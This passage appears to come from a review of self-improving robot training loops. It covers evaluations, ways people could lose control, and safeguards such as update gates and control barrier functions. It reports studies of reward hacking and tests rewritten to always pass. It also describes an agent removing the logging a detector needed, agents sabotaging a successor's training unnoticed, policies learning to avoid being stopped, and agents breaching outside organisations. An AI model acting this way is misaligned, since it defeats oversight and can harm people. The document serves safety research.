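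In simulation, the rewritten harnesses raised the average score in unfamiliar scenes from 9.7% to 43.3%. On tasks not included in the practice episodes, the average rose from 12.7% to 40.2%. Some revisions fixed specific faults. For example, one harness detected when the arm had jammed against a juice carton and lifted the arm clear before running the policy again. Other revisions replaced the policy altogether. X-VLA, a general-purpose policy, commanded an open gripper at every step on one benchmark, so the revised harness ignored it and controlled the arm from camera images instead. Success on unseen scenes rose from 0% to 87.5% with no contribution from the policy.

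On unseen scenes, the first revision brought the average to 21.4%, about half of what the loop eventually reached. Later revisions could respond to failures of the new harness, but the loop also had several chances to produce a good one. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* includes a control for these extra chances. In simulated tasks, a coding agent did better in all eight comparisons when it repaired its previous program than when it wrote a new one. The repaired program beat the best of several new programs in only five of eight comparisons, which suggests that much of what looks like learning from failure may come from having more tries.

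Further revision can also hurt performance. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues developed a single harness for several robots. On the WidowX robot, revisions after the first raised success on the practice episodes from 65.8% to 68.3% but lowered success on the standard test episodes from 45.8% to 24%, because they adapted the harness to the practice scenes.

The harnesses also acquired memory. One harness recorded how far down an object the fingers had to close, as a fraction of the object's height. Closing at 18% failed to lift a carrot, but closing at 45% worked for both the carrot and an eggplant. Each evaluation started with an empty memory, so the harness carried over only a method of remembering, which is a limited change to how the robot learns from experience. Wu and colleagues report that over 90% of memory reads found an entry, but this doesn't measure how much the memory helped.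 The coding model and its rule for accepting revisions stayed the same, so there is no evidence that the system got better at revising harnesses.

### Seventeen rounds, with and without experience

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysRSI-eval to measure how well language models improve at robot tasks when their weights can't change. In each round, a model makes one graded attempt at a task, then revises a workspace of code, tools and notes that it keeps between rounds. It gets up to 17 rounds for each of 18 two-armed tasks. The tasks use numbered layouts and random seeds, which suggests the attempts took place in simulation.

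GPT-6 Astra eventually solved 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13. But a task counts as solved from its first success onwards, so repeated attempts alone could produce a high total. A model that learns nothing and has a 10% chance of success in every round still has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 rounds.

A separate experiment with Astra removes this problem. It covered six tasks, with two series of six rounds for each, and changed the layout every round. In one version, Astra kept its workspace, grader feedback, images and action records between rounds, and in the other it lost them. In the last three rounds, it succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts with its earlier experience and in 3 of 36 without it. If the attempts were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the attempts come from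 just 12 series and so aren't fully independent.

Removing only the grader's feedback cut Astra's successes to 5 of 36, while removing only earlier images left them at 12. With just the workspace and the feedback, Astra succeeded 17 times. Knowing whether and why an attempt failed appears to matter much more than having all the earlier images.

The experience remained useful when the workspace files were frozen, and models succeeded in 25 of 60 trials on new layouts. In three further cases, models started a task with a workspace pooled from other tasks. For example, Opus 5.5 first succeeded at organising a table in round 7 instead of round 14. These cases are weaker evidence because all three tasks had taken at least six rounds the first time. A task with a 10% chance of success per round might take 14 rounds through bad luck, and a second series would then have a 52% chance of succeeding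 by round 7 without any help.

PhysRSI-eval therefore shows that accumulated experience improves later attempts. It doesn't test whether the models also became better at revising their workspaces.

### A test with the knowledge switched on and off

Luo and colleagues propose a two-round experiment to isolate the recursive relation. In the example of the arm and the mug, a coding agent could revise the robot's training recipe in round one and write down why its changes worked. In round two, two copies of the agent would each revise the recipe again, starting with the same revised recipe, robot data and budget. Only one copy would have the notes from round one.

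The test compares the recipes, so each one is used to train fresh policies from the same starting point, on tasks the agents haven't seen. If the agent with the notes consistently writes the better recipe over repeated experiments, that is evidence for R1.

Several controls are necessary. A third copy could receive equally long notes about something irrelevant, to check whether any extra text changes how the agent works. All copies need the same number of candidate recipes, because the best of ten usually beats the best of five. The notes should contain no ready-made code for the new tasks, or the test would measure copying. To test R2, the improved agent would then have to revise its own instructions or tools, and the resulting agent would have to be compared with one that the original agent had revised.

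Running this comparison on hardware takes a long time because each result requires a search for a recipe, several training runs and a test of every policy. Suppose a search takes 5 robot hours, and each recipe is then used to train three policies on each of two new tasks. If each policy takes 2 hours to train and is tested in 100 one-minute trials, each recipe takes 27 robot hours, including the search. Coding agents also vary from run to run, so one pair of recipes proves little. With ten pairs, the agent with the notes would have to win at least nine for a conventional test to rule out chance. Ten pairs require 540 robot hours, plus 50 for the first-round searches, or almost 25 days of continuous work on one robot. This total excludes resets, repairs, the irrelevant-notes control and all of R2. Gripper wear could change the results over those weeks, so the two versions would have to alternate.

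### Papers that use the name

Luo and colleagues conclude that existing studies provide evidence of improvement in behaviour, in later learning and in learning procedures, but that no physical study they reviewed isolates a recursive gain. Zhou and colleagues define physical recursive self-improvement differently, but they also find that the literature they surveyed does not yet demonstrate it.

Other work from October 2026 also uses the term, but none of the results described here meets either standard. Li, Yu and colleagues call the whole process of repeated trial and revision physical recursive self-improvement, but by the stricter definitions their experiments show self-improvement that is not recursive. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* says that its recursion applies to the robot's skill programs, while the agent that writes them keeps the same weights, tools and diagnostic method. It also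 describes two similar systems, EmbodiedEvo, which raised success on new scenes from 8.5% to 30.2%, and EmbodiedRSI, which reached 71.3% on a real robot. Neither included a control that separates learning from picking the best of several attempts.

*AdaRSI* (2026) examines when a robot's VLA needs retraining, after the system has tried other instructions, starting poses and approaches. Choosing the right repair is a useful part of a learning procedure. To count as recursive, the system would also have to learn from its earlier repairs how to choose better ones, and a matched comparison would have to show that improvement.

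The models that do the revising have improved a great deal because companies keep releasing better ones. In PhysRSI-eval, under the same rules, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 of the 18 tasks, GPT-6 Sol solved 7 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12. Part of that difference comes from better control of the robot, since the newer models also scored higher on their first attempts. But a robot that relies on such a model for its revisions could start improving much faster after a software upgrade, without having learned anything about how to improve itself.

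## How could people lose control of a robot that trains itself?

People can lose the ability to direct, correct or stop a robot even if its improvement never becomes recursive. A policy that retrains every night on its own attempts may be enough. This loss of control could happen in four main ways. An update can take the robot outside the conditions in which engineers tested its safety guard. The robot can learn to satisfy the judge that decides whether it succeeded, instead of doing the task. The system can change that judge, or the rule for accepting updates. Updates can also spread through a fleet faster than people can review them.

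Researchers have demonstrated only one of these on a real robot arm: a policy that learned to satisfy its judge. The evidence for the others comes from simulation, software, or separate parts of the process.

### A guard tested on an earlier version

A safety guard limits or overrides the policy's commands, for example by stopping the arm when a hand comes close. Engineers test the guard with a particular version of the policy, and the result may not hold for the next version.

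Suppose the guard triggers when a hand is 5 centimetres away, takes a tenth of a second to react, and then slows the arm by 1 metre per second every second. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second stops within 1.5 centimetres. But training penalises every time step, so the policy gets faster with practice. At 40 centimetres per second, the arm needs 12 centimetres to stop, so it hits the hand even though the guard works exactly as it did in the test.

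A fixed speed limit would prevent this accident only while its units stay the same. Luo and colleagues point out that if an update changes the scale that converts the policy's outputs into movements, engineers would have to recheck any limit stated in the old units.

Some learned guards predict failures from the policy's internal features, but Zhou and colleagues note that an update can change both those features and the situations the robot gets into. If false alarms then become more frequent, raising the alarm threshold stops them, but it can also hide a real decline in safety.

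Parts of this process have occurred on real robots, where policies trained with Recap and HIL-SERL got faster. Zhou and colleagues cite a simulation study by Coursey and colleagues (2026) in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safety. The full sequence, from harmless practice to a collision that the guard should have prevented, is still conjecture.

### Satisfying the judge instead of the task

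A failed grasp can get a passing score for three reasons. In an ordinary error, glare on the mug leads the judge to misread the image. In exploitation, the judge has a consistent flaw, such as passing mugs wedged against the table edge, and training makes wedging more common. Interference changes the scoring itself. Luo and colleagues distinguish changing the judge's input, by moving the camera so that it can't see the grasp slip, from changing the judge, by editing the program that checks the grasp.

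None of the three requires an intention to deceive. The term "reward hacking" often covers both exploitation and interference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for instance, defines it as getting a high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Separating the two helps a team find the cause of a problem. If the team rescores a fixed set of old recordings and the verdicts change, someone or something has altered the judge. If the verdicts stay the same but more of the newly accepted attempts turn out to be failures, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw, or the camera's view has changed.

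In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence of exploitation on a real arm. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, the general-purpose reward model that SPIRAL's developers also tested. Success rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 percentage points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

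The team then ran the trained policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Two common checks would have missed the problem, because the success rate had risen and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the original policy's simulated attempts, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

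The explanation in *CriticHack* depends on which attempts compete with each other. The training has a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and in the ideal case it changes the share of each kind of attempt according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

where r is the judge's score and β is larger when the penalty is stronger. Most failures barely move a drawer and score low. Suppose that right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts get the same high score, which doubles their weight relative to the other failures. Starting from the shares above, success would rise to about 26%, and wrong-drawer failures to about 21%. A wrong-drawer attempt doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the failures it replaces.

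In the worst case, the score rises but the robot never succeeds at the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports this for a nut-assembly task, apparently in simulation, in which a vision-language model supplied the reward. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), researchers have done little work on how far a robot policy can train against a learned judge before the score stops tracking the task. *CriticHack* doesn't settle the question, because its policy learned its fault in simulation, and it is unknown how quickly the same fault would develop during practice on hardware.

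### Changing the judge or the acceptance rule

Suppose a coding agent is assigned to raise the success rate and can edit the program that checks grasps. The program sometimes rejects good grasps because of glare, so the agent loosens the check. The looser check corrects this error but also passes wedged mugs. The success rate goes up, the update gate accepts the change, and the next policy trains on the wedged mugs. From then on, the robot's progress reports use the looser check.

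The clearest examples come from software. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. A hidden detector checked whether the agent had invented the results of tools it never ran. One modified version removed the logging that the detector needed, without fixing the behaviour. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model rewrote the tests for its code so that they always passed. The researchers had deliberately given it access to the tests to study this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

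ENPIRE's coding agents could not change their scoring or safety limits, and the faulty check that an agent wrote in SEAR was an ordinary error. The idea that a robot system could rewrite its own scoring program and then train on the results is therefore an extrapolation from software. The extrapolation is fairly modest, because the program that scores a grasp is also code.

An acceptance rule can fail even if nobody changes it. Suppose the rule allows each update to reduce a safety margin by up to 2% from the previous version. Twenty updates that each reduce it by 2% would all pass, but together they would remove about a third of the margin.

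### Updates that spread faster than reviews

Suppose 100 robots share one policy and each makes 500 grasps a day. A server trains on their attempts overnight and sends out a new version every morning. One night's update introduces a fault that causes a dangerous grasp once in 10,000 attempts. In a test with 430 trials, enough to tell a 95% success rate from a 90% one, the fault would have about a 4% chance of appearing even once. The fleet makes 50,000 grasps a day, so on average it would make about five dangerous ones on the first day. A single robot would take an average of 20 days to make one.

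The fault also shows up sooner in a fleet, which helps if somebody is looking for it. But by then every robot has it, and any version released during the review will have trained partly on the faulty version's attempts.

Restoring an earlier policy may not remove the fault if the shared data still contain those attempts. Pu and colleagues describe a software experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which a fault persisted. Flawed practice tasks led a self-modifying system to adopt an instruction that made its code insecure. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept it even after the system moved on to clean tasks. The instruction disappeared in a run where the tests explicitly penalised insecure code.

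Robots already share data and policies. The LanguageTable stations all switched to each new policy version, and Luo and colleagues mention OpenBot-Fleet, which uploads recordings from robots that ordinary users operate. The scenario in which a harmful update spreads across a large fleet before people finish reviewing it is conjecture based on such systems.

### What an interruption teaches the robot

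Stopping a robot is the most direct way to control it, but the robot can learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to keep an agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions.

Suppose the arm can reach the mug by a short path past someone's hand, for a reward of 0.9, or by a longer path around it, for a reward of 0.8. An operator stops the arm in half of its attempts on the short path. If a stopped attempt gets no reward, the short path averages 0.45, so training favours the longer one. Training has taught the robot when people press the stop button, but not to keep away from hands, even though its behaviour looks like what the operator wanted. If its cameras show whether anyone is standing near the button, training will favour the longer path when somebody is there and the short one when nobody is.

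Human help can teach a robot to get stuck, because the robot gets credit for the person's success. The HIL-SERL paper warns against long takeovers for the same reason.

Whether forced actions distort learning depends on the update rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimated value of an action towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a) over all actions a

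Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next situation, even if the operator forced a different one. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so a forced stop lowers the value of the actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change.

The proof doesn't cover every way a stop can enter the training data. If a team labels each stopped attempt as a failure, the stop changes the reward, and Q-learning, too, will learn to avoid being stopped. Teams need similar care in assigning credit for a success that follows a human takeover. Luo and colleagues describe one method tested on real robots, TORL-VLA (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't credit the policy's earlier actions with that success.

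Stopping a robot before a collision also hides the weakness that the collision would have revealed. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the records leave out interventions, successes with human help can make the policy look safe on its own.

### When a coding agent runs the loop

A coding agent that runs the training loop may be able to edit the reward, the training code, the reset routine and the tests, whereas a policy for grasping mugs can only output movements. The agent therefore has far more ways to cause the problems described above, by mistake or otherwise. It also needs little guidance. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports that, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. After a single prompt, the system trained a small, weak model, and it then tried various improvements when asked.

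Pu and colleagues point out that research agents can control the experiments, the scoring and the report, so a reviewer may be assessing the agent's own account of what happened. They also describe RSI Control Arena, in which agents try to sabotage the training of a successor model without being noticed. Some attacks succeeded while the agent still did well at its assigned task. Good results therefore don't rule out sabotage, although this test was designed to produce it.

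Stopping the arm is no longer enough, because a training job on a server can continue after someone cuts the arm's power, and the new version of the model may go into service when the power comes back. An agent that reads logs or web pages may also find instructions that other people have planted there. Zhou and colleagues say such instructions must never give the agent permission to change safety requirements or disable a stop.

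In 2026, agents at two laboratories did things they were not authorised to do. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its agents had likely attacked the company Hugging Face. Neither laboratory's tests involved robots, but similar agents are now rewriting robots' training code. Conitzer notes that people still disagree about how much responsibility for such incidents lies with the AI and how much with those who instruct it and choose its environment.

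Human approval may not help much if the person can't evaluate the proposal. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, an engineer will find it even harder to reject an update that a highly capable agent describes as safe.

### How likely is a runaway loop?

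One reason to doubt a runaway loop is that physical training takes time. An arm can't practise faster than it can move, it needs resets and repairs, and even FIND and ENPIRE needed people on hand. A loop that goes badly wrong also tends to stop, because a robot that breaks its gripper can't collect more data. Gains usually shrink from round to round, and no physical experiment has isolated a recursive gain. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic essay, *When AI Builds Itself*, which argues that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The same reasoning applies to how a gripper wears over a year.

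The counterargument is that these limits apply to robot time, and developers are finding ways to use less of it or to spread it across many robots. The comparison of training recipes that would take one robot almost 25 days involves 120 policies, which 120 robots could train and test at the same time. The comparison would then take about 14 hours, not counting resets or repairs: two consecutive 5-hour searches, then 2 hours of training and just under 2 hours of tests. RISE improved its policies through imagined practice, with no new attempts on the robot during that stage. The agents that write the training code can also improve without using a robot. Luo and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains tapered off quickly when a fixed agent made all the modifications, but continued when improved versions modified themselves. In HyperAgents, a similar system, the median score for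 designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot was 0.372 when the part that makes the improvements could also improve itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed, though each figure comes from only five runs.

Problems can go unnoticed even when trials are slow. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can't monitor the physical world as exhaustively as a digital environment. A broken mug is easy to see, but people won't notice that a robot needs more distance to stop until someone's hand is in its way.

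The risk of losing control depends heavily on how far a robot can improve without fresh contact with real objects. The evidence so far suggests that the need for such contact limits improvement. In VLAW, most of the gain came from real attempts, and in PlayWorld, prolonged practice in the world model eventually made the real robot worse. A training loop that runs far ahead of its hardware tests is therefore more likely, for now, to produce a bad robot than a rapidly improving one. But a bad robot can still be dangerous, and new versions can be produced faster than they are tested even if improvement isn't accelerating.

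Conitzer doubts that anyone can yet say much about where recursive self-improvement would lead. He thinks it might fizzle out. If it took off, he imagines three levels: AI that is much better at what it does today but stays mostly digital; AI that acts directly in the physical world, running factories and the robots they build; and AI that understands the world in a way people can't grasp. He doesn't know how one would argue that the second level is likely but the third is not. Robots belong to the second level, so there is little basis for giving a precise probability of runaway self-improvement in the physical world.

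He also analyses the decision to start such a process as a game between two parties. Each party gains 1 from starting a process, and each process does expected damage r to both parties. If the damage adds up and r is 0.75, each party does better by starting whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up at −0.5 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 1.5, neither has a reason to start. But if a second process adds no further damage, because one is enough to cause the disaster, then at r = 1.5 each party does best to hold back unless the other starts. Slow hardware would give competing robot makers more time to agree to hold back, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to start once a competitor has.

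## What must be shown before the loop runs without supervision?

A robot that improves without supervision practises, judges its attempts, retrains and deploys the new version while nobody watches each step. People therefore depend on evidence they gathered in advance. Safety-critical industries organise such evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

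For a robot that trains itself, the argument has six parts. Practice must be safe, because most of the other evidence comes from it. The success judge must be trustworthy, because the update gate compares the judge's scores. The gate must keep out bad updates, and limits at run time must handle dangers too rare for the gate to detect. People need a way to stop both the robot and its training, and they need fresh evidence after each change. Zhou and colleagues find that most existing work tests safeguards one at a time, and that there is little evidence on whether a robot stays safe when it revises its own learning procedure.

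### Safe practice

A robot can do damage while it learns, even if the trained policy is safe. The evidence therefore has to cover everything the robot does during a round, including resets, recoveries and trials of versions that the gate later rejects.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the robot a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 whenever the arm presses on something too hard. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward whose average cost stays within a limit d:

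maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

A common way to enforce a limit on average cost is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. SafeVLA applies constrained learning to VLAs. Zhou and colleagues point out that a limit on the average still permits individual accidents. With a limit of d = 0.01 per attempt, a robot that makes 500 grasps a day could press too hard five times a day and stay within the limit. The method also protects only against what the cost measures, so if the cost counts only forceful contacts, the robot is not penalized for spilling hot coffee on someone.

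Zhou and colleagues cite Safe Continual Domain Adaptation as evidence from hardware. The method pretrains a policy in varied simulations and then penalises changes to its most important parameters. In robot experiments, it kept unsafe behaviour under control on average in the tested conditions. Another study restricted a quadrotor's trials to controller settings that a statistical model predicted to be safe. Such predictions can become invalid when the policy or the machine changes, and practice has to pause if no available trial looks safe.

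Recovery RL uses a second policy, the recovery policy, to return the robot to safety. A learned network called the safety critic estimates the chance that an action will lead to a safety violation, and the recovery policy takes over if the estimate crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, an arm carrying a mug towards the table edge would turn back once the estimated risk passed that level. Luo and colleagues report that Recovery RL was tested in simulation and on a surgical robot. But the critic may underestimate an unfamiliar danger, and the recovery policy can help only while a safe way back exists.

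### A judge the robot cannot change

The team has to use a protected evaluation to show that the success judge is accurate on the current policy's failures, including harmful attempts that look like successes. Luo and colleagues suggest building this evaluation from held-out physical trials, raw measurements that the system can't overwrite, dedicated instruments and human review. In the mug example, a force sensor could write to a log that the training system can read but not edit, and a person could inspect a sample of mugs for cracks.

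No such check can reveal every failure, so Luo and colleagues recommend stating which failures each one can reveal and which components it relies on. They also recommend storing the judge's version with every label. If version 12 turns out to have passed cracked mugs, the team can find and remove the affected training data.

A test can also wear out through reuse, even if nobody edits it. *RoboACE* (2026) keeps its final evaluation outside the improvement loop.

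Separate permissions protect the judge from the software that proposes updates. In the arrangement Luo and colleagues describe, the updater gets only the file, network and robot access that its current experiment needs. An independently controlled service keeps authority over emergency stops, workspace limits, safety-critical calibration and the deployment of new versions. Each proposal comes with a record of the model that generated it, the code it changes, the data and judge versions, and the test results.

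*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a software system in which a gate accepts or rejects each change that an improver proposes. The improver can't edit the acceptance criteria, and the gate can't accept a change based on old tests alone. The developers checked these and three other rules on all 72 possible inputs to the gate. In one run, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a planted change that only made the model more confident. A robot's gate could be simple enough to check in the same way, but nobody can list every physical outcome that its judge might get wrong.

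ENPIRE's coding agents improved real robots while its scoring and safety services stayed locked, which shows that the arrangement is practical. The result doesn't show that the scoring stays accurate over many rounds, or that the locks would hold against an agent that tried to get around them.

### Deciding which updates to accept

An update gate that accepts any higher score lets through many useless updates. If the old and new versions are equally good, the new one scores higher almost half the time when the number of trials is large. A confidence-based gate instead accepts the new version L′ only if

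lower confidence bound on J(L′) − J(L) > 0

Suppose the current policy grasps the mug in 30 of 50 trials and the candidate in 40 of 50. The measured gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37 points, so the candidate just passes. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes an automated loop for improving robot policies, uses a stricter standard. The loop accepts a candidate immediately only if the gain is at least 1.5 times the half-width of the interval, or about 26 points here. A smaller gain needs confirmation on paired episodes, in which both versions face the same situation, as *SAGE* (2026) also recommends.

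Testing an update with high confidence can take a lot of robot time. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, studied gates that accept an update only if it improves performance on the new task and loses no more than a set margin on old ones. One gate used a standard bound based only on the range of possible results. With three comparisons, a 5-point margin and a 5% error allowance for the whole series of updates, it needed 4,229 pairs of episodes per comparison, even if the two versions behaved identically on every old task. At two minutes per episode, the 25,374 episodes would take one robot about 35 days of continuous work.

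The other gate counted how often the old and new versions disagreed. If they never disagreed on an old task, 117 pairs were enough for that task, which would take just under eight hours. Proving a gain on the new task can take more.

Ma and Wu compared the gates across 32 random seeds in a very simple simulation, in which each attempt was a single push and ten tasks arrived one after another. With 2,000 test episodes per stage, the gate that counted disagreements accepted 31.6% of the 256 updates, and the range-based gate accepted none of them. With 20,000 episodes, the first gate accepted 89% and the range-based gate still accepted none. Ma and Wu saw no accepted update that broke the gate's requirements.

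They then let the gates' decisions influence later training, with 2,000 episodes per stage:

| Rule | Final success |
|---|---|
| Never update | 31.4% |
| Range-based gate | 31.4% |
| Gate that counts disagreements | 59.6% |
| Accept every update trained with replay of old examples | 100% |
| Accept every update trained without replay | 28.1% |

The range-based gate made no errors because it allowed no learning. In this simulation, updates trained with replay never caused a measurable loss of old skills, whereas most updates trained without it did. A gate's value therefore depends on how often training produces a bad update. Ma and Wu did not test a VLA or a physical robot, where updates may change old behaviour far more often, so the success of unconditional replay doesn't show that robots can do without gates.

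A less demanding gate worked in *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent controlled a simulated arm, and a second agent revised the first agent's harness. When the researchers accepted every revision, success on the training cases fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds. They then tried a champion-challenger rule, which accepts a revision only if it succeeds more often than the current version on the same fixed cases. With 100 rollouts per version, success on separate tasks rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds.

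If the two sets of 100 test rollouts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The number of training rollouts also mattered. With five, the only accepted revision raised the training score from one success to two, and success on the separate tasks ended at 47%, below the starting level. With ten, training success reached 70%, but success on the separate tasks was only 54%. The champion-challenger rule uses no confidence bound, so it needs large batches to avoid accepting revisions that scored well by chance. Wei and colleagues tested the rule on a harness, and it may behave differently when used to accept or reject retrained policies.

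Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tried out a check that a new policy must pass before it is accepted. Their system, Robo-COP, uses a language model to choose between a vision-language-action model (VLA) and scripted movements, and fine-tunes the VLA on skills that succeeded. The old policy stays available as a fallback while the newly trained one is on trial. To be accepted, the new policy must improve the skills it was trained for without reducing overall success or performance on previously accepted skills by more than a set margin.

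Across ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP scored 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for an unchanged VLA and 65.8% for one retrained on a fixed schedule with every new version accepted. The gate can't take all the credit for the 8-point advantage over the fixed schedule, because Robo-COP also decided when to train. The gate did reject 5 of 12 candidates, including the first candidate on each of four tasks. On three of those four tasks, the fixed schedule did worse than the unchanged VLA.

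On a real arm, average success over three tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. All of that gain came from one task, where the accepted update raised success from 7 to 14 out of 20. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. On another task, an update forced through without verification succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for the unchanged policy. Chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Robo-COP's gate prevented harm. Each candidate was tried for only ten episodes on the real arm, and the gate uses margins, not a confidence bound. The experiment shows that a gate can run on hardware, but not that it reliably keeps out dangerous updates.

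Over a long series of updates, the gate also needs an error budget. If the total chance of a false acceptance is to stay below δ, update k can receive the allowance

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

These allowances add up to δ over infinitely many updates. With δ = 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%, so later updates need more trials. Ma and Wu use this schedule, and *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026) offers it as one option. The rule that paper uses in practice violates three assumptions of its guarantee, for example by reusing overlapping data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also aims to keep errors within a budget for the whole process.

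The version used for comparison matters too. If the gate always compares a skill with its first version, success could rise from 30% to 90% and then fall to 26% without exceeding the allowed 5-point drop. Ma and Wu therefore raise the standard whenever the gate's own tests confirm that the new version is at least as good.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate that always finishes can both reject every change that isn't an improvement and find every available improvement. Their proof covers arbitrary programs, including ones that refer to the gate itself. A team can still test a grasping policy in stated conditions, but the proof is a reason to limit claims based on the gate's results to those conditions.

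### How many clean episodes rule out rare harm?

Gates usually compare success rates, and a dangerous movement may be far too rare to affect those. If each episode has a probability p of harm, n episodes in a row are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the data leave open at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that harm occurs less than once in 10,000 episodes therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without harm. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 robot hours, or 42 days of continuous work. If one harmful event occurs, the total rises to about 47,000 episodes. A perfect score in 100 trials, the best result in many of the hardware experiments, is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, which is 300 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

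The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, that they resemble the robot's real work, and that a person or an automated check detects every harmful event. If half of those events go undetected, the bound doubles to 6/n.

An update can invalidate all of this evidence because the new policy may behave differently. A robot that retrains every night can complete at most 720 two-minute episodes with each version. If none causes harm, that only shows that harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 240 episodes. A hundred robots could complete 30,000 episodes in ten hours, but they would have to work away from people because the policy would still be unproven.

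### Limits at run time

A safety guard that stays the same across updates can reduce the amount of new evidence needed. For harm that the guard is meant to prevent, the risk is

P(harm) = P(dangerous command) × P(guard fails, given a dangerous command)

If the policy issues a dangerous command in fewer than 1% of episodes, and the guard fails to stop it in fewer than 1% of those, harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to bound each probability, although the chance that both bounds hold may be only 90%. After an update, the team would repeat the 300 tests of the policy. It could keep the guard's results only if the new policy's dangerous commands were of the same kind as those in the guard's tests. A faster arm, for example, would require new guard tests.

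Control barrier functions keep a robot inside a set of safe states. Let h be the distance between the arm and a hand, minus a 5-centimetre margin. The guard allows only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The arm may therefore approach quickly from far away but must slow down as h nears zero. With α = 2 per second, an arm 15 centimetres from a stationary hand may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second, and one 65 centimetres away at up to 120 centimetres per second.

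The guarantee holds only if the arm can brake as quickly as the barrier function requires. If it can slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 72 centimetres to stop from 120 centimetres per second, so it hits the hand. The distance measurement, the reaction time and the model of how the hand moves also have to be right. Zhou and colleagues cite a test on a real Segway in which the barrier function allowed for limited errors in camera measurements. The test is evidence that the method can tolerate sensing errors within a known range, but not that it can protect a person the camera never sees.

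A shield enforces written rules, such as "the gripper must never close while a hand is in the marked area". It checks each proposed action against a model of what could happen next, and replaces actions that would break a rule. It can't protect against a hazard missing from the rules or the model. Frequent corrections can also hide an unsafe policy, so the log should record both the policy's proposed action and the one the robot carried out. The robot loses the shield's protection if the team removes it after training.

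SAFE uses a VLA's internal features to try to detect when the model is about to fail. Its alarm threshold comes from conformal calibration. In a simple version, the team records the highest warning score in each of 99 successful rollouts and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of those scores. The next successful rollout then has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm if it is exchangeable with the 99, which roughly means it comes from the same policy and conditions.

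Calibrating the threshold on successful rollouts limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector catches failures. A detector that produced random scores would have the same false-alarm rate and miss about 95% of failures. A warning also doesn't make the response safe, since an arm that stops suddenly may drop what it is carrying. After each update, the team would need to recalibrate the threshold on successful rollouts from the new policy.

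Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers have validated guards, shields and monitors only in narrow settings. They call it an open problem to test these safeguards over several generations of a robot that revises itself.

### Stopping the arm and stopping the loop

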